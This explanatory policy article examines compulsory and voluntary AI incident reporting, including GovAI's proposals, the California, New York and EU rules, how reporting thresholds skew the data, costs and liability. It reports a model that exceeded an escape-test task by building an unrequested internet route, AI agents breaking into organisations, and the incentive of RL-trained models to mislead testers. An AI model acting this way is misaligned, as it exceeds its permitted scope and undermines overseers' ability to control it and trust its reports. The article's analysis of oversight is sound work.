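Collecting reports from several groups also helps. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of worker. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported, compared with the 14% of harmful events that hospital reporting systems captured. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the collision reports and added details to another 7%. Airlines have an easier task, though, because a bird in an engine is much easier to notice than a wrong dose or a biased credit score.

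Leading AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also have a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It is unclear how they use it, and information shared only among competitors adds nothing to the public record.

### Proposals for a wider duty

GovAI recommended seven changes in September 2026. Two would bring in many more events, by making near misses reportable and by including incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. KQED describes a case that shows why the second matters. In April a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, but it also built a route to the wider internet, which was not part of the task. A rule that exempts evaluations would exempt both the escape and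 the extra step.

GovAI also recommends requiring developers to preserve specified data and making it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Better tracing might have helped with the attempted hacks of the Canadian government's archives, where researchers couldn't tell whose agents were responsible. Other recommendations include independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, follow-up to make sure developers fix what failed, and a trial of safe harbours for companies that report early. None of the seven recommendations explicitly requires developers to search their logs, so the detection problem would remain.

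Other proposals would have more parties report incidents. Matias and Zhang argue that a threshold based on computing power misses many agents, because an agent's danger depends on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Because developers can't see what people do with such models, Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy a model. They also want infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

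In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose combining compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals, and reports from the public and journalists. Each type covers a weakness in the others. Voluntary reporting in American health care left gaps and produced data that analysts couldn't compare, while a compulsory scheme receives only what its rules cover. Dixon and Frase also propose that everyone use the same classification and that an independent agency investigate the causes of major incidents, as transport safety boards do.

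Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Because of this problem, which crash investigators don't face, investigators of AI incidents would need the underlying logs.

### How compulsion would shift the balance

Even if every company obeyed, a reporting law could badly distort the reported shares of misuse, accidents and autonomous harm. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 events, 60% are misuse, 30% are accidents and 10% are autonomous harm. Somebody is injured in 3% of the misuse cases, 10% of the accidents and 1% of the autonomous cases. A further 10% of the misuse cases and 30% of the autonomous cases are cyberattacks that injure nobody.

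| | All events | Reports if only injuries count | Reports if cyberattacks count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 600 (60%) | 18 (37%) | 78 (56%) |
| Accident | 300 (30%) | 30 (61%) | 30 (22%) |
| Autonomous harm | 100 (10%) | 1 (2%) | 31 (22%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 49 | 139 |

Depending on the reporting rule, the same events make accidents look dominant or only as common as autonomous harm. California's actual rules would have a more extreme effect. Two of their four definitions describe a model that escapes control or deceives its developer, and the rules exclude ordinary fraud and chatbot accidents, so most reports could be about autonomous harm even if it was rare. China's rule would skew a register differently because, as Wei and Heim note, it requires companies to report "illegal content".

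A law that covers only the largest developers also leaves out misuse of downloadable models and accidents at banks, hospitals and employers. California's law is narrow partly because of political compromise. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists changes that legislators made to meet opposition, including raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, excluding smaller models and dropping independent audits.

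Reports under the EU's AI Act will undercount accidents involving medical AI. When an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 of the Act requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries to patients are reported under the separate rules on medical devices.

Companies may also report too much. Filing saves a company money when it costs less than the fine for silence multiplied by the chance of being fined. If the fine is $1 million and filing costs $20,000, a company saves money by reporting any incident with more than a 2% chance of a fine. If scrutiny and lawsuits raise the cost of filing to $500,000, the threshold rises to 50%, and the company will keep most doubtful cases to itself. Doubtful cases are likely to involve agents, since it is often unclear whether an agent escaped control or made a mistake. The same law could therefore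 inflate the autonomous share if filing costs little or shrink it if filing costs a lot, depending on how companies expect the state to treat them.

Secrecy would keep much of this information from the public. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. EU reports go to different bodies, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. The AIID and AIM will therefore gain nothing from most reports. The yearly summaries in California and New York will be anonymous, so nobody will be able to tell whether adding their totals counts an incident twice. The states' reporting forms must ask for the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. They need not ask whether anyone intended the harm, so a state that wanted to publish the shares of misuse, accident and autonomous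 harm would have to work them out from the descriptions.

A federal register could at least prevent the double counting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that combines incident reporting with independent audits and overrides state law in three areas.

### Cost, liability and trade secrets

Compulsory reporting costs money, and including near misses could cost much more. If a safeguard stops 99 harmful actions for every one that gets through, requiring a separate report for each near miss would mean 100 times as many reports. The EU's code suggests a cheaper approach by letting developers group similar incidents and supply near misses as aggregate data when they report a serious incident. A regulator could go further and ask every developer for its total number of near misses each quarter and the number of agent runs it had checked,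 which would give a rate as well as a count.

Companies also worry that a report will become evidence against them. The European Commission says that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. New York's law gives individuals no right to sue under it, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk management and insurance, but victims may still have claims under other laws. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes safe harbours from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Protection that covers only the report, as in aviation, leaves victims' claims intact, whereas protecting companies from liability for the event itself would sacrifice those claims for better data. For voluntary schemes, IAPS also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get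 it back in instalments while they take part in good faith.

Trade secrets and the risk of copycat attacks justify withholding methods, but not totals, dates or types of harm. Protecting developers' anonymity is harder, because the law covers only a handful of them. If a summary mentioned one cyberattack in July, readers would probably guess which developer was involved, so officials may be tempted to publish very little.

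California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and stricter bill in 2024, arguing that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Data collected under SB 53 could do the same. The law's first summary, due from January 2027, could truthfully report no critical safety incidents in a year when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an Australian government portal and several other organisations.
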